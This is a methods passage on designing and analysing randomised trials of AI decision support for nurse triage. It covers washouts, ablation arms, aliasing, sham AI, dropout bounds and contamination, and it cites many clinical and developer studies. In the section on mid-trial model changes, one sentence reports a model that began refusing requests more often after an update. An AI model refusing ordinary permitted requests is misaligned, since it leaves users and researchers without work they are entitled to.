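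Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in 17 of the studies, mainly because of reading order. They warn that rereading tends to favour whichever condition comes second, which was often the one with AI. When they excluded seven studies that had no washout or didn't report the order, AI still appeared to raise sensitivity from 61% to 74%, about as much as before. This is weak evidence that memory of the cases doesn't explain the gain, but it doesn't show that session effects are small, because a study can have a long washout and still run every unaided session first.

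In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists might recognise patients in anonymised research data after a short gap. Each participant reported on ten chest X-rays, believing that the study was about a reporting tool. At least 24 hours later, they saw 12 more, six of them from patients they had already seen, and had to say whether they remembered each patient. The main analysis covered 33 radiologists, whose median gap was 35 hours.

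They said they remembered 50% of the repeat patients, but also 20% of the new ones. Some of their correct answers must therefore have been guesses or a vague sense of familiarity. If they guessed equally often for both kinds of patient, they truly recognised about 37% of the repeat patients:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.37

The figure is a poor estimate of r in a reader study and could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the second X-ray of each patient was a follow-up image, and an identical image would probably be easier to recognise. But recognising a patient doesn't mean remembering one's earlier diagnosis, and most studies wait much longer than 35 hours, so the figure may instead be too high. Only 33 of the 76 radiologists who finished both parts had data complete enough for the main analysis. The experiment shows that a day or two is too short to rely on forgetting,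 but it doesn't show whether four weeks is enough.

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions in which readers see the same cases. It says longer gaps may be advisable and asks companies to support any other interval with data. Four weeks is a sensible convention, but the FDA cites no study for it. The guidance is not binding and excludes triage and notification software, so it doesn't set a standard for the nurses' tool. Regulators still require evidence, however. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from review before sale, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

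Written triage cases may need a longer gap between sessions than X-rays. A nurse may remember a beekeeper with a swollen tongue for months, while one normal chest X-ray looks much like another. The evaluator can test the gap in a pilot by mixing a few new cases into the second session and asking nurses, after they rate each case, whether they have seen it before. As in the X-ray experiment, the new cases show how often people wrongly claim to recognise a case. If nurses say they recognise a much larger share of the old cases than of the new ones, the gap is too short or the cases are too distinctive.

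A long gap between sessions limits recall of earlier cases, but it also gives other conditions time to change. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, which tested whether radiologists could read scans in a brighter room, researchers waited more than six months because of an earlier finding that people recognise repeated images. During a gap that long in a triage experiment, nurses may change jobs, gain experience or start using another AI tool, and the company may update the tool being tested. *Validation of digital microscopy* describes a similar trade-off in pathology, where the washout must be long enough to limit recall but also determines how long the study takes.

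### Never showing a nurse the same case twice

The four-sequence design avoids this conflict. No nurse sees a case twice, so she can't copy an earlier answer, and the gap only needs to be long enough for rest and for temporary habits to fade, which may take a few days. Each case still appears in both conditions, because half of the nurses rate it with the AI and half without. Nurses should agree not to discuss the cases between sessions, because the cases one nurse has rated may be ones a colleague has yet to rate.

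This design is less precise than the fully crossed study. With 60 cases, each nurse gives 30 aided and 30 unaided ratings, and the standard error is about 1.8 points instead of 0.7 to 1.3. Part of this difference comes from having half as many ratings. The evaluator could make up for that part by adding another 60 cases, so that each nurse rates 60 with the AI and 60 without. This takes each nurse as long as rating the original 60 twice and lowers the standard error to about 1.3 points, but somebody has to write the extra cases and experts have to agree on their reference answers.

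The rest of the difference comes from comparing the same nurse on the same case. If nurses are very consistent, a design without repeats would need about 15,000 ratings to match the precision of the fully crossed study's 4,800. This saving matters most in fields such as radiology, where expert readers are scarce and each case needs a confirmed diagnosis. Written triage cases are cheaper to produce and probably easier to remember, so the 40-nurse trial would gain more from adding new cases than from having nurses rate old ones again.

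## Using ablation to find which part of the assistance matters

A well-run trial can show that nurses rate cases better with the tool, but the tool changes several things at once. A nurse may look at the case a second time, spend longer on it, learn a fact she had missed, and read an explanation and a confidence score. She also believes that an AI is advising her. Ablation means removing or replacing one component to see what it contributes, as the reply to the ChatGPT Health test did with the answer format.

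### A control arm for each component

| Component | Control arm that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Second look | Nurses answer unaided, then reconsider without advice |
| Extra time | Unaided nurses get as many seconds per case as aided nurses use |
| New information | Nurses see the facts that the tool adds, such as earlier visits, without its suggestion |
| Explanation | Nurses see the suggestion without the explanation |
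| Confidence score | Nurses see the suggestion without the score |
| Belief that the adviser is an AI | Nurses see the same suggestion but think a colleague made it |

The effect of a second look is easy to miss because one common design always includes it. A clinician answers unaided, sees the AI's advice and answers again, and the researchers compare the two answers. All seven clinical studies that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses to test its theory used this design, including one in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips. The design is cheap to run and lets each clinician serve as her own control, but any further thought can also improve the second answer, and the researchers credit the AI with all of the improvement.

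*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI as a first or second opinion, found that clinicians' scores for practical decisions were 14.9% higher with an AI second opinion than with conventional resources alone. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In some of those 52 cases, the score might have risen on a second look without AI.

Randomizing another part of a study doesn't solve this problem. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* randomly assigned 50 physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain who was either a white man or a Black woman. This makes the comparison between patients fair, but the study still measures the effect of AI advice by comparing decisions before and after it.

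The evaluator can fix this by asking clinicians to reconsider a random selection of cases without advice. The selection has to be random because a prompt that appeared only after wrong answers would reveal the mistake.

### Adding a component and removing it

Suppose the 40-nurse trial tests the suggestion and the second look separately and together, with these invented accuracies:

| | Without advice | With advice |
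|---|---|---|
| One look | 70% | 76% |
| Second look | 73% | 77% |

The full package raises the score by 7 points. Adding advice alone raises it by 6 points, from 70 to 76, but removing advice from the full package lowers it by only 4, from 77 to 73. Adding a second look alone raises the score by 3 points, and removing it from the full package lowers the score by 1.

The answers differ because advice and a second look correct some of the same errors. Summing the separate gains gives 6 + 3 = 9 points, which counts the shared corrections twice. Summing the losses gives 4 + 1 = 5, which leaves them out, since each component still catches those errors when the other is gone. The interaction measures the overlap:

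(77 − 76) − (73 − 70) = 1 − 3 = −2 points

A trial without the advice-only cell would find 70% with neither form of assistance, 73% with a second look alone and 77% with both. These results would suggest that the second look adds 3 points and the advice adds 4, but they would not show that advice alone could achieve 76%. Measuring the interaction requires a full factorial design with all four cells.

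Which figure to use depends on the decision. A hospital whose nurses rate each patient once should expect to gain 6 points by showing them suggestions. If its nurses already reconsider every rating, it should expect to gain 4. A hospital that already shows suggestions and has nurses reconsider their ratings can save time by dropping the reconsideration, and would lose about 1 point.

With ten nurses per cell, the interaction has a standard error of about 6 points, as in the time-limit example. Here that is three times the size of the interaction. If every nurse rated 15 cases in each cell, differences in skill would cancel and the standard error would fall to about 3.6 points. But a nurse who gets used to reconsidering her answers in one cell may start doing so in the others.

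Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether radiologists saw AI predictions and patients' clinical histories. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes a version in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four information conditions. On average, the histories improved performance but the AI predictions didn't. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both drew on the same X-ray. A triage tool that displays a patient's history beside its suggestion might therefore help nurses even if the suggestion were useless.

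*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, a 2 × 2 experiment, found that the effect of the type of AI support on patients' trust depended on when the doctor received it. The researchers excluded 189 of the 850 respondents for failing manipulation checks, which test whether people noticed the version they were given. People who overlook a component can't reveal its effect, but excluding them after random assignment can unbalance the groups.

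Taking a component away from people who have used it can also introduce the skilling effect described earlier. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* measured that effect separately. One group sorted 60 tissue samples with AI and another sorted 60 without it, and then both groups sorted 25 more without AI.

### Testing four of eight combinations

Suppose the evaluator wants to vary the AI, the time limit and the framing of the cases, which can be nurses' notes or patients' own words. That makes eight combinations. To save work, the evaluator tests only four:

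| Time limit | Framing | AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nurse's note | Yes | 79% |
| Yes | Nurse's note | No | 70% |
| No | Patient's words | No | 70% |
| Yes | Patient's words | Yes | 65% |

The plan looks balanced, because each factor takes each of its values twice. The estimated effect of the AI is

(79 + 65) / 2 − (70 + 70) / 2 = 72 − 70 = 2 points

In this invented example, however, the AI really adds 5 points under all conditions. Without it, nurses score 74% on untimed notes and 70% with either the time limit or the patients' words. With both, they score 60%, which is 6 points lower than the two separate losses would predict. The evaluator has used the AI only where both difficulties are present or neither is, so the extra 6-point loss falls entirely on the aided side. The estimate is therefore

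true effect of the AI + half the interaction of time limit and framing = 5 + (−6) / 2 = 2

Statisticians call these two effects aliased because the four cells can't separate them, however many nurses take part. The other four combinations would give an estimate of 8 points, and all eight together would give the correct estimate of 5.

Aliasing affects the other factors too. Here, the estimated effect of the framing includes half of the interaction between the AI and the time limit, which could be large, judging by the experiments on time pressure. Testing four combinations is reasonable if there are good grounds for thinking that such interactions are small. With 40 nurses, though, testing all eight doesn't make the estimate of the AI's average effect less precise, because five nurses per combination still puts 20 in the aided arm and 20 in the unaided arm.

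### Explanations, summaries and recommendations

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested dose, or that suggestion with an explanation of which patient data mattered most. The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85, so the explanation seems to have added no influence. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so extra time doesn't explain the shift.

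The study measured influence rather than benefit because these cases had no agreed correct dose. It also found no correlation between how useful doctors found the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice, so asking nurses whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for removing it and measuring what changes.

An explanation can also add new information. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared no AI, an AI diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a map of the image regions behind it, and a diagnosis with four example images that other physicians had linked to that diagnosis. The example images might improve accuracy by serving as reference material, even if they show nothing about the AI's reasoning.

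Comparisons like these are fair only if the advice is right equally often in each arm. The easiest way to ensure this is to write the advice beforehand. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* gave each participant 18 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations, with 2 incorrect ones in each of 3 blocks, and didn't tell participants the ratio.

The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues compared no AI, a screen that summarised the findings as clinicians heard them, and a screen that also made a recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the summary as with no AI (95% interval 0.79 to 1.98), and 1.44 times as high with both as with the summary alone (0.96 to 2.14). Neither difference was significant, although both together differed significantly from no AI, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped.

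Chance or easier cases, rather than the recommendations, may explain part of the full package's advantage. Among final answers that clinicians chose before any recommendation could appear, 64% were right in the full-package condition and 55% in the summary condition, even though the two displays worked the same way up to that point. The 64% excludes decisions in which clinicians later corrected a mistake, but there were only 16 of these.

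### Three kinds of advice on sepsis

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians between four and six complicated sepsis cases. Five experts had already rated every treatment plan the physicians could choose. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one type of AI advice and showed it on all but one randomly chosen case.

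| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when the advice recommended a treatment than when it named options to avoid. None of the three types of advice differed significantly from no advice, though the recommended treatment came close (p = 0.077).

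Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians did much better with the recommendation than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. That is an easy standard to beat, since physicians without advice also beat it comfortably. The more interesting possibility is that a questionable recommendation made physicians reconsider. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a plan next to it on the treatment grid in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this difference wasn't significant. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

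If they are right, a request to reconsider might achieve much of the same benefit without any AI. No group received one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the advice. The three types of advice also differ in how many plans they mention, which ones, and whether they point towards or away from those plans, so the 13-point gap between the best and worst types can't be attributed to any one of these features.

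### Advice during or after the first judgement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) varied when advice appeared. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right for 92.5% of pairs. In the last of three experiments, 86 people worked without advice, with advice shown alongside the faces, and with advice shown only if their first answer disagreed with the AI, after which they answered again.

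The published percentages make it possible to work out how often people were wrong, as a share of all decisions:

| | Person wrong, AI right | Person wrong, AI wrong | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 9.8% | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| Advice shown with the faces | 5.6% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| Final answers, with advice after disagreement | 4.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

People did better with either timing than they did unaided, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two timings. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. The table shows the opposite for this experiment, since people given delayed advice made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong.

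The conclusion rests partly on how often people agreed with advice they saw. In the delayed condition, they saw the advice only when their own answer differed from it, so those cases are a selected group. People who had made the same mistake as the AI saw no advice and had no reason to reconsider. No condition had people reconsider without advice, so reconsidering alone could account for part of the improvement from 11.7% to 6.8%.

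The other two experiments let people request help, which creates a similar problem. In one, people could ask for the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They did so for 12.6% of pairs and were less accurate on those. The researchers call the scores detrimental, but people probably asked for them when they were unsure or distrusted the advice. The fair comparison is between blocks where the scores appeared automatically and blocks where they were optional, because the order of the blocks was random. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two.

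In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds, whereas people in the face-matching experiment switched 44% of the time when the AI disagreed. One reason may be that people in the face-matching experiment had to answer again, while the radiologists could leave their first answer in place. "Advice after the first judgement" therefore describes several designs, and a triage evaluator should test the one that the hospital will use.

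### Removing the user from the conversation

An evaluator can also remove the human and test the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use any sources they would normally use at home. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose one of five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

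| | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| People using the models | fewer than 44.2% | fewer than 34.5% |

People using the models were no better than the control arm at choosing a course of action and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost both before and after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. Users' final answers included one even less often, by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had left out important information in their first message, though seven of them added some later. In another pair of conversations, two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but only one mentioned that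 the headache came on suddenly. The model advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Removing the user changed several things at once. The models alone received the whole scenario and answered the two questions separately, while people had to decide what to type, interpret the replies and answer both questions together. Another arm could show people the model's answer to the full scenario. The main problem would be what users type if people then did about as well as the model alone, or how they use the reply if they still did badly.

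Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with an AI playing the patient. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They did much better than real people, which makes them a poor replacement for human participants.

Most people in the control arm used a search engine or went straight to trusted websites, most often the National Health Service's, and others relied on their own knowledge. The trial therefore compares chatbots with people's usual sources rather than with no help, so the chatbots may have been useful without being more useful than a search. Measuring whether they helped at all would require an arm with no outside sources.

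The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models have superseded all three, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current chatbots perform. The design remains useful, because a newer model could score higher when tested alone and still fail to get the necessary facts from its users.

### Sham AI

A sham AI is a system that participants believe is working but that gives no real help. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it separates the effect of believing in an AI from the effect of the AI's advice.

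Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told 66 people that an AI would adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task to their stress levels. There was no AI, but the screen showed it as active in one half of the experiment and inactive in the other. People responded in 604 milliseconds and were right 90.1% of the time when they thought the AI was active, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when they thought it was inactive. Practice between the first and second halves had a larger effect, 23 milliseconds and 0.8 points, but counterbalancing kept it from distorting the comparison.

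The effect is too small to matter much in practice, and belief may not be the cause. When asked afterwards, 10 of the 64 people in the final sample said they hadn't believed in the AI and 27 said they had been suspicious, yet the effect on speed didn't vary with belief. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), an earlier study with word puzzles, found that descriptions of a sham AI raised people's expectations but didn't significantly change their error rate.

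Expectations are also hard to lower. Kloft and colleagues told half of their participants that the system had made earlier users perform worse, but those participants still expected to do better with it. An evaluator therefore can't count on a discouraging description to cancel nurses' enthusiasm for AI.

Sham advice goes further by showing recommendations that contain no useful information. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw AI labels that wrongly classed patients as more or less sensitive to a drug. Most gave more doses to the patients labeled highly sensitive, whatever they thought of AI in general. This is evidence that clinicians can follow an AI's label even when it is wrong. To find out whether they follow it because it comes from an AI, researchers would need to give another group the same labels from a human source.

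For triage, a sham tool could display a message that the AI is monitoring the case, without suggesting an urgency level. Comparing it with no tool would measure the effect of believing that the AI is monitoring the case, and comparing it with the real tool would measure what the suggestions add. Randomly chosen urgency levels would be a poor placebo, because many would be wrong and would lower nurses' scores.

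### Medics who didn't know the adviser was an AI

Researchers can also provide real AI advice and hide its source. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a trial that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran with the American defence research agency DARPA in October 2025 to test whether medics are more willing to delegate triage to someone who shares their priorities.

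The scenarios had no correct answer. For example, a medic might have to decide whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first, or choose between two comparably injured people, only one of whom shared the medic's military background. Desktop and virtual-reality exercises measured each participant's priorities. An AI then simulated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was an AI.

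Dstl reports no results, but slides from the American programme behind the trial describe related experiments. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues found that 64 US military medical staff trusted decision-makers more when their choices resembled the participants' own, though the correlation was weak (about 0.22). Participants willing to delegate chose an AI that matched their priorities over a baseline version in 85% of forced choices, but a forced choice can't show how many would delegate to either in an emergency.

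Concealing the source of advice prevents people's enthusiasm for AI, or dislike of it, from affecting how they judge the advice. This is most useful when participants' beliefs would otherwise differ between arms. Nagendran and colleagues compared other doctors' doses with an AI's, but the doses differed, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the source from that of the content. They also discuss an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which experts felt more confident when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, although their accuracy didn't change.

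In the battlefield trial, an AI produced both the matching and the conflicting medic, so the comparison would have been fair even if everyone had known about the AI. Because the AI was hidden, the trial tested whether medics would delegate to what they took to be a like-minded person, rather than to a like-minded AI. A factorial design could test both by telling a random half of the medics that the adviser was an AI.

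Concealment also makes the experiment less realistic. Nurses in a hospital will know that the suggestions come from an AI, which may help them watch for the kinds of mistakes it makes. Concealment also requires deceiving participants, so they need an explanation afterwards and a chance to withdraw their data. Earlier participants may then tell later ones about the AI.

Hiding the source of the results from people who only judge them has fewer drawbacks. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed diagnoses and orders for 80 patient visits without knowing whether each set came from one of two models or from the original clinicians. For the 40-nurse trial, it makes sense to tell the aided nurses that they are using an AI and to hide the source only from the people who score the answers.

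## Keeping the arms comparable during the trial and in the analysis

The two groups of 20 nurses can grow less alike once the trial begins. Nurses may drop out, ask a chatbot for help or swap tips, and the company may update the tool. Afterwards, an analyst can undo the benefit of random assignment by leaving out the wrong people or adjusting for the wrong variable.

### When one arm loses more people

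An arm looks better than it should if its weakest members drop out. Suppose all 20 aided nurses finish and average 75%, but four of the 20 unaided nurses quit and the other 16 average 73%. The AI seems to add 2 points. If the four who quit would have averaged 58%, the whole unaided arm would have averaged 70%, and the true effect is 5 points. If instead the aided nurses who struggle most with the tool quit, the tool looks better than it is.

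A table showing that the arms were similar at the start doesn't rule out uneven losses later. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment at a full-day workplace training event, the groups matched on job level, experience with AI and years at the company, but 55% of the treatment group and 37% of the control group produced no document on the final task. Sometimes the control arm loses more people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people gave up AI assistants, about 26% of the control group and 14% of the treatment group dropped out.

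Researchers can estimate how much harm uneven dropout might have done by trimming the fuller arm, a method known as Lee bounds. In the example, 80% of the unaided nurses finished, so the analyst removes 20% of the aided nurses, which is four people:

- Without the best four, who averaged 87%, the other 16 aided nurses average 72%. The AI's effect is 72 − 73 = −1 point.
- Without the worst four, who averaged 63%, the others average 78%. The effect is 78 − 73 = 5 points.

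For nurses who would have finished in either arm, the effect therefore lies between −1 and 5 points, before allowing for chance. The method assumes that working unaided makes some nurses quit but doesn't make anyone stay who would otherwise have quit.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used two methods to handle uneven dropout. The group that debated its beliefs with a chatbot lost 32 people, while the other two groups lost 3 and 0. The main analysis included the dropouts and assumed that their beliefs hadn't changed. The researchers then calculated Lee bounds, which excluded zero for every effect that had been significant, although some of the confidence intervals around the bounds reached zero.

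Excluding people after assignment can cause the same problem as dropout. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the researchers excluded people who had failed a pretest question, which left 85 in the AI group and 83 in the control group. When they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group as a check, it still solved fewer test problems than the control group (78% against 89%).

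Losing contact with even a few patients can matter when the outcome is rare. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm, about 2% in each. The researchers lost contact with another 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. These were only about 1% of all patients, but the 61 equal more than half the number of known failures in the AI arm. If treatment failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rates would be 3.4% in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm. If it failed for none of the 61 and all of the 29, they would be 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing outcomes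 could change which arm has the lower failure rate.

The best approach is to prevent dropout by keeping sessions short and paying the same amount for finishing in both arms. If a nurse leaves, the evaluator should keep the cases she has rated and ask why she left. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends watching for uneven dropout during the trial, because it can be a sign that one condition is harming people.

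### METR's developers who wouldn't work without AI

Some people refuse to take part in a trial if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that such refusals had made its second experiment on software developers unreliable. Its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, had found that experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second began in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first and 47 new ones. The developers chose more than 800 tasks from their own projects and described each one to METR, which then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. They recorded how long each task took.

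| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have become more useful between the two studies, but both intervals from the later study include zero effect. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

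Recruitment had become harder because more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but that the lower pay contributed.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in a METR survey that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This had already happened to some extent in the first study. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

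The timing was also unreliable. Some developers had AI agents work on one task while they worked on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken. Others reported that they chose different kinds of task because they had AI, or that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

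METR believes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones people expected AI to help most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 40% on a third of tasks and by 5% on the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is about 17%, but if developers withhold the tasks with the 40% saving, the measured saving is 5%.

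The argument is plausible, but it assumes that AI saves more time where developers expect it to. METR's first study found that developers' estimates of their speed-up could be quite unreliable. The timing problems could also have pushed METR's estimates in either direction. So it is reasonable to think that METR understated the speed-up, but its figures aren't a strict lower bound.

If developers withhold a task before random assignment, the tasks with and without AI remain comparable, but the result covers only tasks that developers were willing to do without AI. Abandoning a task after assignment confounds the comparison. If developers give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the finished tasks in that arm are shorter, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

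METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

The percentages don't carry over to triage, because METR measured the time people spent on software projects, not the accuracy of short clinical judgements. Refusals will probably occur in triage too, once nurses have come to rely on a tool. Nurses can hardly withhold tasks in the 40-nurse trial, where the evaluator chooses the cases, but in a real department an unaided nurse might pass a confusing patient to an aided colleague. Timing could also be a problem there if nurses start on the next patient while they wait for the tool. The evaluator should record how many nurses decline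 to take part and why, and ask everyone before the draw how much they expect the tool to help. If those who decline expect much more help than those who join, the result may not apply to the tool's keenest users.

### AI use in the unaided arm

Contamination occurs when people in the unaided arm use AI or learn from those who do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One expected cheating to be a bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug.

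Contamination makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is, whether the AI helps or harms. Suppose the tool adds 8 points, but the unaided nurses secretly consult an equally good chatbot on a quarter of their cases. They gain 2 points, so the measured effect falls to 6.

An unaided arm has become harder to define because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. A nurse who looks up a symptom may get AI advice without asking for it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of laboratory work in which 77 novices could use chatbots and the internet and 76 others could use only the internet. The control group used laptops and a network that blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them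 out didn't change any conclusion.

Whether to block AI in the control arm depends on the estimand. A developer may want to know how the tool compares with no AI. A hospital whose nurses already ask chatbots for help may want to know what the tool adds to that. In that case, nurses without the tool should keep their usual resources, and the evaluator should record what they use. The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study recommended stating which technology or way of working the AI replaces. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends that researchers specify and justify the control condition, which could be no tool, a placebo interface, a different tool or standard practice.

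The evaluator then has to check that people comply. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* used a browser extension that detected ChatGPT messages, along with participants' own reports. The practitioners suggested using restricted laptops and letting people admit at the end, without penalty, that they had used AI. They also warned that rewarding good performance may tempt the control group to cheat. They suggested removing people who break the rules, but if struggling nurses are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves a stronger unaided arm. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and report the result without them as a check, as Hong and colleagues did. For 60 written cases, the simplest solution is a supervised session on computers that open only the cases.

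### Advice shared between the arms

Aided nurses may also tell their colleagues what they learnt from the tool. Paskov and colleagues call this "spillover" and reserve "contamination" for direct use of AI. If the shared advice is good, spillover also makes the AI look less useful.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same Kenyan clinic chain, Penda Health. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In education sessions, it discussed real examples of the AI's warnings, and it chose skilled users at each clinic to share tips. Unaided colleagues in the same clinics could easily have picked up some of these lessons, which would have made the tool look less useful. Penda also coached the aided clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The study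 therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and this campaign, and the coaching could have made the tool look more useful.

Penda also ran the AI for the unaided clinicians, logging its warnings without showing them, so that it could compare how often each group left a serious problem unresolved. In the first month, the aided clinicians did so only slightly less often than the unaided ones. Penda concluded that many aided clinicians were ignoring the warnings, and it ran the campaign in response.

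To limit spillover, the evaluator can ask the nurses not to discuss the cases. The evaluator can also put the arms in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did, or schedule them at different times of day, provided that each arm gets its share of early and late sessions. If nurses can't avoid sharing advice, the evaluator may need to randomise whole sites.

### A model that changes midway

A company can update its AI during a trial without telling anyone. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing requests more often while the practitioner's team was preparing a study, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

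The direction of the bias depends on the update and on when each arm works. Suppose the old version adds 8 points and the new one adds 2, and that half of the aided decisions come after the update. If both arms work over the same weeks, the comparison is fair, but the measured effect is 5 points, which is not the effect of either version. If one hospital's nurses use the old version and another's use the new one, a difference in results between the hospitals may look like a difference in how well nurses use AI.

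With written cases, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running the tool on all 60 cases beforehand and showing every aided nurse the saved suggestions. A trial with real patients needs a fixed version of the tool. Agweyu and colleagues specified one release of GPT-4o, fixed its settings and recorded the versions of its instructions. In the earlier Penda study, the clinic chain kept adjusting the tool in February 2025 but treated that month as an induction period, separate from the main comparison in March and April. If a company won't guarantee a fixed version, the evaluator can run the same few test cases through the tool every day and check whether its answers change.

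Researchers sometimes want the AI to change during a trial. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as companies released them, including ChatGPT-5 six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. They therefore measured the effect of access to the newest models over that summer, not of any single model. One of the trial's organisers wrote for METR that companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. A study that fixes the version is easier to interpret, but the version may be out of date by the time the results appear. Readers can judge whether it is only if they know which version the researchers tested. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state the exact version.

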